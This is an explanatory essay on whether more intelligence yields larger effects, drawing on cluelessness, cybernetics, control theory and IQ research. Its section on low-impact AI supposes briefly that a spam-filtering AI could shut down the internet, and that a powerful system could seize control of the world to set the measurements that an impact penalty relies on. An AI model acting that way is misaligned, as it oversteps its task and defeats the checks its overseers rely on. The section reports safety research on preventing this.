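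Shiller reconstructs Lenman's argument from two premises, neither of which depends on Hitler. The first is that acts that affect who is born change more and more of the people in later generations. The second is that a world of different people would have a very different history. Shiller explains that one changed person leads, on average, to at least two in the next generation, four in the one after that, and so on. If the number exactly doubled each time, one changed birth would lead to more than eight billion after 33 generations.

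Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that even trivial acts affect who is born. Her example is stopping on the way home from work to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when both people reach every later point on their journeys, so they delay or speed up others by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child goes on to do is partly an effect of helping the old lady.

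If this is right, a fool's total impact may match a genius's. A genius might spend the afternoon developing a vaccine while a fool drives around looking for a parking space. Both delay strangers, and within some centuries each afternoon's delays will have changed who exists almost everywhere. The vaccine still has its intended effects, but they may be a small part of its inventor's total impact.

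Greaves considers two reasons why the distant effects might not matter. The first is that they fade, like ripples on a pond. She replies that what one child does in a lifetime usually matters more than helping one person cross a road, and that the number of different children grows with each generation. The second is that good and bad effects cancel out. Some will, but a large remainder is likely. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average after 10,000 effects and about 800 after a million, because the average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

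### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves asks how people can choose well when they can't foresee most of the consequences, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*. She distinguishes two kinds of case. In *simple* cases, the unforeseeable effects could follow just as easily from either option. Helping an old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it's equally plausible that not helping her would.

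These effects will probably dominate what actually happens, but they add nothing to the difference in *expected value*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In simple cases, people can therefore decide based on what they can foresee.

This solution assumes that two possibilities are equally likely if no evidence favors either, and Lenman rejects that principle. In its general form, it leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that a book has a plain cover. You could give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not red, or one tenth, because red is one of ten colors. Greaves accepts that the general principle fails but thinks some restricted version must be right. For example, if you know nothing about a coin except that someone is about to flip it, any probability for heads other than one half seems arbitrary.

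In *complex* cases, the reasons on each side do not mirror each other. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, and one can reasonably argue that a larger population would be good overall or that it would be bad. It is unclear how to weigh these arguments, and nothing justifies assuming that they balance exactly. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

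The distinction matters less for the size of effects than for ethics. In a simple case, the good and bad possibilities balance, but the effect is large either way. You can be nearly certain that an act will change the world enormously without knowing whether it will change it for the better. Greaves's solution may guide the decisions of both the genius and the fool, but it doesn't make their total impacts differ more.

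Intelligence can contribute more in complex cases, because research can make some effects foreseeable. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) describes how the charity evaluator GiveWell investigated four ways distributing bednets might do harm, including making mosquitoes resistant to insecticide and drawing skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. GiveWell concluded that none of the four was likely to outweigh the benefits.

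Shiller disputes the claim that ordinary acts have vast distant effects. If many events are genuinely random, an act leaves an enormous number of possible futures open, and later chance events may outweigh its influence. Shiller imagines two coins, one that lands heads 98 percent of the time and one that lands tails 98 percent of the time. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the other coin replaces it for the next toss. The tenth toss will match the bias of the coin tossed first about 83 percent of the time, but the hundredth will match it only about 51 percent of the time.

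Similarly, Richard's mercy made it possible for Hitler himself to be born. But after 2,000 years of wars, marriages and accidents, the chance that someone like Hitler would come to power might be almost the same with or without that mercy. This argument resembles Lorenz's proposal about tornadoes. It requires genuine randomness, and it defines an effect as a difference between two sets of probabilities rather than between two histories. By this measure, the accidental effects of both the genius and the fool shrink toward zero, and the vaccine can again distinguish the genius from the fool.

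### Which effects should count?

Someone who wants to keep treating large effects as evidence of intelligence could count only directed effects, count only effects that survive disturbance, or credit a trigger's effect to whoever built the system it sets off. Natural selection is a hard case for all three approaches because it produces intricate designs without foresight.

Natural selection works because living things vary, pass on some of their variations, and have more offspring if they inherit helpful ones. Suppose one organism in a million has a variation that gives it a 1 percent advantage in each generation. Unless bad luck eliminates the variation early, it will spread to half the population in about 1,400 generations. Many steps like this can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye with a lens without any planning.

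| Cause | Is its effect directed? | Does its effect survive disturbance? | Did an intelligent builder set it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | No | Yes | No |
| Cyanobacteria | No | Yes | No |
| Book that falls on a detonator button | No | Yes | Yes |
| Butterfly, if it can cause a tornado | No | No | No |
| Natural selection | Only if direction doesn't require foresight | Yes for eyes and wings, probably not for particular species | No |

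Counting only directed effects removes the most counterexamples. It also removes the accidental effects of parking a car or helping an old lady. Natural selection is harder to classify. Eyes spread because earlier eyes had helped the animals that had them, not because of what eyes would later do, so on a strict reading they are not directed effects.

A strict reading also excludes much of what animals achieve by learning. A pigeon may peck a button only because pecking brought food before, without anticipating anything. A looser reading could include every process that reliably favors a certain kind of result, but that would cover natural selection as well as the pigeon. The defender would then have to call natural selection intelligent, or admit that something unintelligent has had enormous directed effects. Yudkowsky's requirement of efficiency would count heavily against calling natural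 selection intelligent, but an inefficient process can still have large effects.

The second repair can use a distinction that Friederich takes from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward. A causal link is *insensitive* if it would still hold in many other circumstances, as when a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather or people's moods. It is *sensitive* if small changes would break it. Friederich imagines that helping the old lady causes two people to meet and have a son, Max. Countless other details of that day's traffic were just as necessary, so it is arbitrary to single out the help as "the" cause of Max. Friederich uses this to explain why people aren't responsible for such effects, but it would also justify ignoring most of the fool's accidental impact.

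Requiring an effect to survive small disturbances doesn't exclude the asteroid, which would have been catastrophic even if conditions that day had been slightly different. Natural selection's broad results also seem to survive disturbance, since wings evolved separately in insects, birds and bats. Flint's stricter test, which requires recovery from disturbance, excludes the asteroid but not a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a push.

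Even when a person's effect is insensitive, it may not reflect their intelligence. In another of Friederich's examples, Alice is on her way to catch a boat when she reaches a fork in the road with no signpost. Under a wide range of conditions, her choice will determine whether she catches the boat, but she can only guess which road to take.

Tracing effects to a builder works well for the book that falls on the button, because engineers arranged for a light push to release four billion joules. It doesn't work for an avalanche, because nobody built the snow that a skier sets loose. It also conflicts with how people usually talk about causes. According to a 2009 MIT ethics handout, *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, we often treat a causal chain as broken when someone else acts voluntarily or a coincidence intervenes. If a thief uses a stolen password, most people would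 say the thief caused the loss, not the programmers who built the bank's system.

Natural selection creates a further problem, because it produced the brains of the engineers who built the detonator. If we always trace a system's effects to whatever built it, even the Moon landing becomes an effect of natural selection, which does not plan. A defender could stop at the most recent intelligent builder, but would then need to know which builders are intelligent before looking at their effects, and the evidence reading was meant to let us infer intelligence from those effects.

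None of the repairs makes the size of an effect a good guide to intelligence. A king who orders his army to burn down a city has an enormous directed effect that doesn't depend on small details, but a child on the throne could give the same order. A watchmaker who fixes a tiny spring changes almost nothing, yet few people could do it. We have to ask how hard each result was to achieve with the means available to recognize the watchmaker's greater skill. Size is then evidence of intelligence only when a larger effect is also harder to achieve, so the repaired claim is mainly about difficulty.

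### Intelligence and the survival of a species

Survival might seem a better test than energy or burned cities, since a species has to survive before it can do anything else. Klotz uses it to question the value of general intelligence. He accepts that humans are the most consequential species in history by virtually any measure of immediate ecological impact. But he argues that we judge success by technology and control of the environment because our intelligence is good at producing them. He proposes a lineage's duration as a more neutral standard.

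Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. The animals that survived the Chicxulub impact tended to be small, eat a varied diet, and live in burrows or water. Klotz notes that paleontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive, and that mammals' brains grew larger only after the extinction.

Klotz cites two studies of living animals. One found lower death rates among birds with relatively large brains, and the other found a higher risk of extinction among larger-brained mammals, which have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. A large brain could therefore help an individual survive while making its species more vulnerable.

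Klotz also describes an "existential risk paradox", that general intelligence seems to be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. By his figures, humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Intelligence may not be the only such strategy, since grazing animals can eat all the food on an island and then starve, though this does not usually put their whole species at risk.

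Klotz makes several concessions. Humans have existed for only about 300,000 years, which is too short a record to show that intelligence is harmful, and today's ancient lineages survived while many others may have died out. Humans can also pass on knowledge about dangers through culture, and a long existence isn't the only thing that matters. The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because they are a group of several genera, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Mammals as a group have existed for roughly 200 million years.

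A sufficiently intelligent species might deliberately prevent a mass extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid, which no other species could do. Klotz finds this objection the most compelling, but he replies that no species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction, and that humans have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to control them. Past extinctions can't settle the question, because no animal alive at the time of the Chicxulub impact could have foreseen the asteroid and acted on it. Long survival isn't reliable evidence of intelligence either, since horseshoe crabs have lasted so long with so little of it.

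## When does greater intelligence change little?

Under most definitions, a computer locked in a steel box is a counterexample to the guarantee reading, which holds that more intelligence always brings more effect. Few intelligent things are that isolated, so it matters more how often ordinary conditions limit their effects in a similar way. The more often this happens, the weaker any tendency for more intelligence to bring more effect can be.

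### From thought to result

A butler is expecting a dinner guest but doesn't know which of three people it will be. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. This is an exercise from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a 1956 textbook by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. The butler can please whoever comes, with gin for Mrs. B and sherry for either man, but only if he gets through five steps:

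- Information: he has to find out who is at the door. If he must pour the drink beforehand, his best choice is sherry, which suits only two of the three.
- Prediction: he has to know how each guest will react to each drink.
- Choice: he has to settle on the right bottle before the guest gives up and asks for water.
- Means of acting: the cellar has to contain something suitable. If it holds only whisky, knowing the guests' tastes doesn't help.
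- Motive: he has to want the guest to be pleased.

Greater intelligence mainly improves prediction and choice. Suppose the other three steps each have an independent 90 percent chance of going well. If a cleverer butler has an 80 percent chance of predicting and choosing correctly, instead of 40, his overall chance of success rises from about 29 to 58 percent. But if the cellar has a 1 percent chance of holding a suitable drink, instead of 90, the same improvement raises his chance of success from about 0.3 to 0.6 percent, a gain ninety times smaller.

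Central banks may once have had everything they needed to keep prices stable except accurate predictions. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, a newspaper column, the economist Milton Friedman (2003) argues that they always had the means, because they could control the amount of money. But before the 1980s they followed a theory, which he attributes to Keynes, that the amount of money didn't matter. They used monetary policy to keep interest rates low, and inflation swung widely. After they changed their theory and their goal, they kept prices far more stable with the same tools. Friedman admits that this account is oversimplified.

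A chess player with ten seconds left may fail to choose the winning move because finding it would take a minute, even though the player can see the pieces, the rules are simple and the player wants to win. Thinking faster would help. In tic-tac-toe, thinking faster soon stops helping, because most adults can learn to play without ever losing, and a superintelligent player could only draw against someone who has learned this.

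The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, editor of the magazine *Elle*, kept his intelligence but lost nearly all means of acting when a stroke in 1995 left him unable to speak or to move much more than his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. Each word took about two minutes, so an ordinary typist can write more in an hour than Bauby could have dictated in a day without sleep. Doubling his intelligence would not have doubled the number of times he could blink. Some cleverness did help, because the assistant shortened the wait by reciting the letters in order of how common they are in French. The memoir reached many readers because publishers and translators supplied means that Bauby lacked.

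Impact often depends on other people. A discovery, for example, can change biology only if biologists use it. Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, but hardly any biologists used his findings until 1900. His impact then rose enormously, but he had died in 1884, so greater intelligence cannot explain the rise. Social barriers to talent can similarly delay or prevent recognition.

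The impact of Mendel's paper also depends on what it is compared with. Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns, two of the botanists who drew attention to the paper in 1900, had obtained similar results in their own experiments. If Mendel had never published, biologists would probably have learned the laws of inheritance at about the same time. Compared with that outcome, the effect of his paper may be modest, even though he was more than thirty years ahead of everyone else.

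An intelligent agent can sometimes work around a blocked step. The butler could phone the guest in advance or send someone out for brandy. The calculation above leaves out this possibility because it treats the steps as independent. But a workaround also requires information, means and motive. Bauby, for example, could not have arranged the recited alphabet without someone to recite it.

### A system designed to change little

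Motive can hold back a system that has everything else, and engineers might do this on purpose. An AI system with the goal of filtering spam from an account could achieve it by shutting down the internet. To prevent this kind of success, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving the system a goal of the form

$$U = u - \mu R$$

An AI system can be designed to maximize u − μR, where u rewards the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The design puts an upper limit on u that the system can nearly reach without much difficulty, and no limit on R. The small extra reward for filtering spam slightly better then can't make up for the penalty for transforming the world.

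The baseline for R is a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the system on. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the starting signal has to pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system compares what it expects if the signal gets through, an event called X, with what it expects if the gas blocks the signal, called ¬X. The two worlds can never match atom for atom, so the comparison uses millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

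$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

V is the full set of measurements in a possible world w, so R is the largest difference that switching on the system makes to the probability of any one set of values. If some set of values has a probability of 2 percent with the system off and 5 percent with it on, R is at least 0.03. But with billions of measurements, every exact set of values may be extremely improbable either way, so R could be tiny even if the system changed nearly everything. Adding up the differences across all the sets would avoid this problem.

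Another way to measure impact is by how much evidence an observer would need, some decades later, to tell whether the system had been on. Someone who lived in 19th-century London and left no trace that anyone could now detect probably had very little impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to penalize an AI for accidental effects, like the tornado supposedly caused by a butterfly. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of the apricots in it, and Alice wins an extremely close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it. The system's estimate of Alice's chances was about the same with or without the breakfast, so the penalty is close to zero.

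If the design worked, a more intelligent system would tend to have smaller side effects, because it would be better at foreseeing and avoiding them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if greater intelligence guaranteed greater impact. People already try to limit side effects, as when a skilled surgeon removes a tumor through a smaller cut than a clumsy surgeon would need.

Nobody knows how to make the design reliable. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an extremely powerful system might take control of the world and set all the measurements to any values, so the penalty has to stop it before it takes control. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, concludes that even defining low impact still raises many problems.

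### Friedman's thermostat

A system sometimes seems to change little only because observers use the wrong baseline. Suppose a thermostat keeps a house at 20°C during a winter when the temperature outside ranges from −10°C to 10°C. The furnace burns more fuel on colder days. Someone who saw only the fuel bills and the indoor temperatures would find no relationship between them, and might conclude that the furnace was useless. But if an unheated house would be as cold as the air outside, the furnace keeps this one 10 to 30 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be. Comparing the indoor temperature with the previous day's doesn't reveal this effect.

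Economists call this *Friedman's thermostat*. Friedman's 2003 column compares US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of a room with a reasonably good one. Between 1988 and 1997, money changed hands faster and faster, which would normally push up prices, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, held money supply growth to 3.2 percent a year. When money began to change hands more slowly, the bank let the supply grow by 7.5 percent a year. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout, so a chart of money growth and inflation would make money look unimportant, although Friedman believed it was important.

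Friedman's column doesn't discuss this statistical problem, although other economists had once raised it in criticizing him. Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, credits John Kareken and Robert Solow with pointing out that a perfectly successful monetary policy would show no correlation with economic activity.

Peston proves the point with a simple model. For example, suppose 80 percent of any gap between a country's output and its normal level carries over to the next quarter, and a new random shock with a variance of 1 arrives each quarter. (Variance measures how widely a quantity fluctuates.) The government can change its spending to offset the part that carries over.

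| Policy | Variance of output | Correlation of spending with next quarter's output |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 2.78 | None to measure |
| Half the ideal response | 1.19 | −0.4 |
| Ideal response | 1.00 | 0 |
| One and a half times the ideal response | 1.19 | 0.4 |

The half-strength policy removes more than half of the variance, but it looks harmful because high spending tends to come before low output. The policy that overreacts removes exactly as much variance but looks helpful, and the ideal policy looks as if it does nothing. Peston concludes that the correlation between spending and output doesn't show whether a policy works. The right comparison is between the variance with and without the policy.

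*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) reports the same pattern in a simulated controller designed to hold a variable at zero against a random disturbance.

| Pair | Does one directly cause the other? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's output and the variable | Yes, each affects the other | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and the variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and controller's output | No, only through the variable | −0.999 |

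Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The correlations are therefore effectively zero wherever one thing directly causes another, and the only strong correlation is between two things that affect each other only indirectly. More data would not help, because the controller's function is to remove the correlation between the disturbance and the variable it controls.

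An analyst can still measure such effects. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) gives the example of a house whose owner adjusts the heating and cooling a little carelessly. If the records include the outdoor temperature, the indoor temperature and the settings, an ordinary statistical analysis correctly finds that the weather and the controls have equal and opposite effects. If the owner never made a mistake, the settings would follow the weather so exactly that the analysis could not separate their effects. Someone would then have to turn the system off and see what happened.

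Ashby judged a regulator by how well it keeps disturbances from affecting the thing it regulates. Suppose a buyer tests two heated water baths for a day with the same drafts and cold objects. The first bath's temperature record shows every disturbance, while the second's is nearly flat. The second bath is better because the buyer can't tell from its record what happened to it. Similarly, a family with a skilled provider may go through hard times without noticing them.

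A good regulator can therefore have a large causal effect without any visible change, so such cases don't count against a link between intelligence and effects. But they do show why the link may weaken, since a regulator can't remove more disturbance than there is. If a thermostat already keeps a house within half a degree of its target, a perfect replacement can bring the temperature at most half a degree closer. In Peston's model, even the ideal policy leaves a variance of 1, because each new shock arrives after the government has decided.

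### Ashby's law

The number of available responses can also limit a regulator. Ashby defines *variety* as the number of distinct states something can be in, and usually measures it as a logarithm, which can be in bits. He imagines a game in which a disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and responds, and a table gives the outcome. If the regulator always made the same response, each disturbance would produce a different outcome. Under that condition,

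$$V_O \geq V_D - V_R$$

where the terms are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses. With nine possible disturbances and three responses, there must be at least three different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses. Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. A photographer with twenty subjects that each need a different setting must have a camera with at least twenty settings. Because the law is a fact about how anyone can fill in a table, no new invention can overturn it.

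One of Ashby's exercises applies the same reasoning to a general. The enemy has ten divisions, and each can vary its movements by a million bits a day. The general's reports come from ten signalers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. That is 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the ten million he would need for complete control of the outcome. Even with perfect reports, he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. A genius in his place would face the same limits, but might make better use of the bits that got through.

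Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how finely someone can adjust outcomes to changing conditions, but not how much destruction a single order can cause. Ashby could therefore claim that Hitler had only one man's control over Germany, even though Hitler's orders killed millions of people.

The law doesn't always require a regulator to have as much variety as the disturbances it faces, although it is often stated that way. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that surroundings often absorb some of the variety, which is called *buffering*. If K is the amount absorbed, the minimum variety of outcomes falls to V_D − V_R − K. For example, a bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, but this is normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in a complicated environment.

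Buffering can also make intelligence less important. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to the same slight disturbance, with a fencer who wears no armor and has to watch and parry every thrust. Greater skill makes the fencer more likely to survive the duel, but it would matter much less if the fencer had a tortoise's shell.

### What a sensor can add

A controller also has to know which response to make. The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much this knowledge can contribute. They distinguish *open-loop* control, in which the controller acts without looking at the system, from *closed-loop* control, in which it senses the system's state before acting. They measure success by the reduction in entropy, or uncertainty, about the state that the system ends up in. Their bound is

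$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \leq \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the reduction with sensing. The first term on the right is the largest reduction any action could achieve without sensing. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C, which is what the controller has learned from its sensor.

Suppose you are at work and your garage door is equally likely to be open or closed. Your remote control has one button, which closes the door if it is open and opens it if it is closed. Whether or not you press it, the door is still equally likely to be open or closed, so you can't reduce your uncertainty about its position without a sensor. A perfect sensor gives you 1 bit of information by showing you whether the door is open. You can then press the button only if it is, which ensures that the door ends up closed and removes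 the whole bit of uncertainty.

Now suppose the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, so its reading carries about 0.53 bits. If you follow it, the door ends up closed nine times out of ten, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits. That reduction of 0.53 bits is the maximum the bound permits, so with this sensor and remote, even a very intelligent person can do no better than press the button when the light is red.

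A better remote could help the child more than greater intelligence would. If it had a button that always closes the door, the child could remove the full bit of uncertainty without any sensor. Touchette and Lloyd make the same point about a controller that can either keep or flip a bit. The controller needs information only because neither action gives the same final value for both starting values.

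Touchette and Lloyd's fuller paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives an example that resembles a thermostat. If a room could be at any temperature within a 16-degree range, and a sensor shows which one-degree band it is in, the sensor provides 4 bits. The controller can then shift the temperature by the right number of degrees, leaving an uncertainty of one degree. Narrowing this to half a degree would take one more bit from the sensor.

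Entropy measures how uncertain the result is, not how good it is. A sensor that was always wrong would be as informative as a perfect one. Someone who believed it would reliably leave the garage open, which would still reduce entropy by the full 1 bit. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general cost functions, which can reflect how bad each outcome would be.

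### One bit that opens a lock

The Touchette–Lloyd bound seems to conflict with the lock described earlier, which lets an agent set ten billion bits after observing only one. John Wentworth originally conjectured that a system that observes N extra bits can perform at most N extra bits of optimization. He counted bits of optimization by giving the system a random goal and finding the highest possible goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the goal from the outcome.

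Wentworth's first example works like the garage remote. If the system can't see the door, its actions don't change the odds that the door ends up open, so it scores 0 bits, but if it can see the door, it can open or close the door at will and scores 1 bit. Observing one bit adds one bit of optimization, which matches the conjecture.

He then refuted the conjecture with a counterexample involving a password. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. A system that knows the password can send any message, which is worth a million bits of optimization. A system that has to guess succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so it averages only about a billionth of a bit. Observing the 50 bits of the password therefore adds a million bits of optimization, or 20,000 for every bit observed.

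This doesn't contradict the bound, because "the largest reduction without sensing" there means the most that any single action could achieve from any starting probabilities, not just those the controller actually faces. These include probabilities under which a blind guess is certain to be right.

The ten-bit version of the earlier lock has one secret bit and ten random target bits, so the entropy starts at 11 bits. The controller's message reaches the target only if the controller gets the secret bit right.

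| Controller | Entropy afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Has to guess the secret bit | 6 bits | 5 bits |
| Sees the secret bit | 1 bit | 10 bits |

Seeing one bit adds five bits of reduction, which is consistent with the bound because the bound permits a total reduction of 11 bits. The open-loop term accounts for ten of these, because if the secret bit were always 1, a controller that always guessed 1 would fix all ten bits of the target without looking. Sensing accounts for the other bit. Touchette and Lloyd summarize their result as saying that each bit of information can improve on open-loop control by at most one bit, but this is true only if the comparison is with open-loop control from the best possible starting point. For the garage remote, no starting point helps, so the open-loop term is zero.

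A slightly more observant person might gain almost nothing in most places, but a great deal if they notice the combination written on the back of a safe.

### When there is little to predict

In some fields, even an expert with perfect information can predict very little. An argument about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning what each further increase is worth, makes this precise with a quantity called *predictive efficiency*:

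$$\eta = \frac{E}{C}$$

E is the mutual information between the available evidence and the outcome a forecaster wants to predict. C is the average number of bits needed to track every difference in the evidence that affects the forecast. If η is low, the forecaster has to track many bits of evidence to gain only a little information about the outcome.

Suppose someone tosses 100 fair coins in front of you, then tosses a bent coin whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads among the hundred. If 53 landed heads, the bent coin has a 53 percent chance of landing heads. The order of the hundred coins doesn't matter, so to predict the bent coin you only need to keep track of the number of heads, which takes about 4.37 bits on average.

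This knowledge is almost useless. If you always bet on whichever side was more common among the hundred coins, you would be right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone who hadn't looked. The share of heads has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 0.05. When a coin's chance of heads differs from one half by a small amount d, its entropy is about 2.89d² below 1 bit. The average of d² is 0.05² = 0.0025, so E is about 0.007 bits. The original argument gives 0.02 bits, nearly three times too high. Correcting this lowers the efficiency from 0.0046 to about 0.0017, which makes the example more extreme.

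Archaeology and long-term political forecasting may be like this, according to the argument, but it includes no measurements of either. Knowledge with a low efficiency can still be valuable. If you could make a thousand separate even-money bets on coins like these, being right 54 percent of the time would give you a better than 99 percent chance of finishing ahead, but an archaeologist with one site to dig or a government facing one war doesn't get that many tries.

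A more basic reply is that an intelligent agent would quickly see that the bent coin is nearly unpredictable, estimate the chance of heads at 50 percent, which loses only 0.007 bits of accuracy, and turn to other tasks. Low returns on one task therefore don't show that the returns to intelligence are low overall. This seems right for an agent that is free to choose among many tasks, and breadth is part of most definitions of intelligence. The reply is weaker if someone has assigned the agent to the coin, or if the result the agent cares about depends on the coin. A farmer who can't predict the weather still needs a harvest, though they might plant a crop that tolerates both rain and drought.

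### Forecasting chaotic systems

The bent coin is unpredictable because of chance. In a *chaotic* system, exact rules may determine everything that happens, but small errors in measuring the starting point grow rapidly. Touchette and Lloyd describe systems in which a small range of uncertainty expands on average by a factor of 2^λ at each step, where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. If the initial error is δ and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the forecast horizon is roughly

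$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If λ is 1, the error doubles at each step. A measurement accurate to a thousandth of the tolerable error then gives a horizon of about 10 steps, and each further 10 steps requires a measurement about a thousand times as precise.

A more intelligent forecaster may find better equations or design better instruments. But once the equations are right, using them more cleverly does not let the forecaster predict the weather further ahead unless the measurements also improve. Lorenz's two weather simulations used exactly the same equations but drifted apart because their starting values differed slightly.

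A system that is hard to forecast may still be easy to control. By the Touchette–Lloyd bound, a controller that can use only actions that spread out uncertainty must gain at least λ bits of information per step to keep it from growing. If it can keep sensing at that rate, it may never need a long forecast. Touchette and Lloyd demonstrated this with the *logistic map*, a simple formula that turns each number between 0 and 1 into the next:

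$$x_{n+1} = r x_n(1 - x_n)$$

With r set to 3.7825, the numbers jump around erratically. At step 50, Touchette and Lloyd switched on a controller that made small changes to r whenever x came close to 0.7355, a value where x would stay if nothing disturbed it. The controller held x near that value until they switched it off at step 150, and the erratic jumps returned at once. It responded to the current error without predicting where x would be a hundred steps later. Nobody has a comparable control for the weather, so people who want to know whether it will rain next month still depend on forecasts, whose range grows very slowly.

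## Do more intelligent people have more influence on the world?

Bad information, missing tools and other people's indifference can keep an intelligent person from changing much. Researchers study how much ability matters in practice by comparing people's scores on cognitive tests with their later achievements. No study has measured anyone's total impact, so each one uses a stand-in such as pay, public office or patents. The test score is also a stand-in, since it samples only some of the problems an intelligent person could solve.

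Many of the results are correlations. If ability and an outcome have a correlation of 0.3, people one standard deviation above average in ability (15 points on most IQ tests) are typically about 0.3 standard deviations above average in the outcome.

### Job performance

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. If you picked two workers at random, the one with the higher test score would be the better performer about 67 percent of the time under the old estimate and 60 percent under the new one, compared with 50 percent by chance.

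The disagreement is mainly about *range restriction*. Employers try to hire able people, so test scores vary less among staff than among applicants, which lowers the correlation measured among staff. Suppose a study of staff finds a correlation of 0.25. A standard formula raises this to 0.35 if staff scores vary 70 percent as much as applicants' scores, but only to 0.28 if they vary 90 percent as much.

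Researchers can measure the narrowing when they test applicants and follow up those who get the job. But in about 80 percent of studies, the people tested already work for the employer, and most got their jobs for reasons other than the test. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that earlier reviews applied the large correction from the applicant studies to all the others. They made no correction in their own estimate where they saw no sound basis for one.

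Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that the range of scores can be substantially narrowed among existing staff too. Sackett and colleagues agree that this is possible, but only if an employer hired no more than one applicant in ten, using a method whose results correlated above 0.7 with the test. They doubt that the average study met those conditions. The true figure for those older studies may still be somewhat above 0.31, because making no correction for narrowing assumes there was none.

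Newer studies show a weaker correlation. The studies behind the 1998 estimate are all at least 50 years old and mostly cover manufacturing jobs. Sackett and colleagues report a review of 113 studies from this century that found a corrected correlation of only 0.23. The review suggests that work now depends more on cooperation, which ability tests predict less well.

Job performance is a poor measure of impact because it ignores how much the job matters. An excellent filing clerk can get a better rating than a mediocre health minister. Performance also depends on effort. In US Army research from the 1980s, soldiers did set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while an observer checked each step. Most people try hard when they are watched for a short time, but not all of them keep it up for months. Sackett and colleagues therefore expect ability to predict people's best performance better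 than their everyday performance. If so, test scores are probably a better guide to what people can do than to the effects they have.

### Pay

Pay, unlike performance ratings, can be compared across jobs. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched the scores of about 59,000 Swedish men on a test they took as military conscripts at 18 or 19 with their average wages over eleven years centered on age 40. Ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 to 3 percent, according to Linköping University (2023).

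*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found no such plateau among more than 350,000 men in Finland and a similar number in Norway. In both countries, ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary note on the Finnish data, reports that 29 percent of the top 1 percent of earners had the highest of nine grades on the ability test.

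Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. The blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) points out that the Swedish top 1 percent contained only about 590 men, and that wages exclude business owners' profits. The Finnish figures include income from entrepreneurship. If the most able high earners often own companies, the Swedish study would have missed some of them, but nobody has shown that this explains the plateau.

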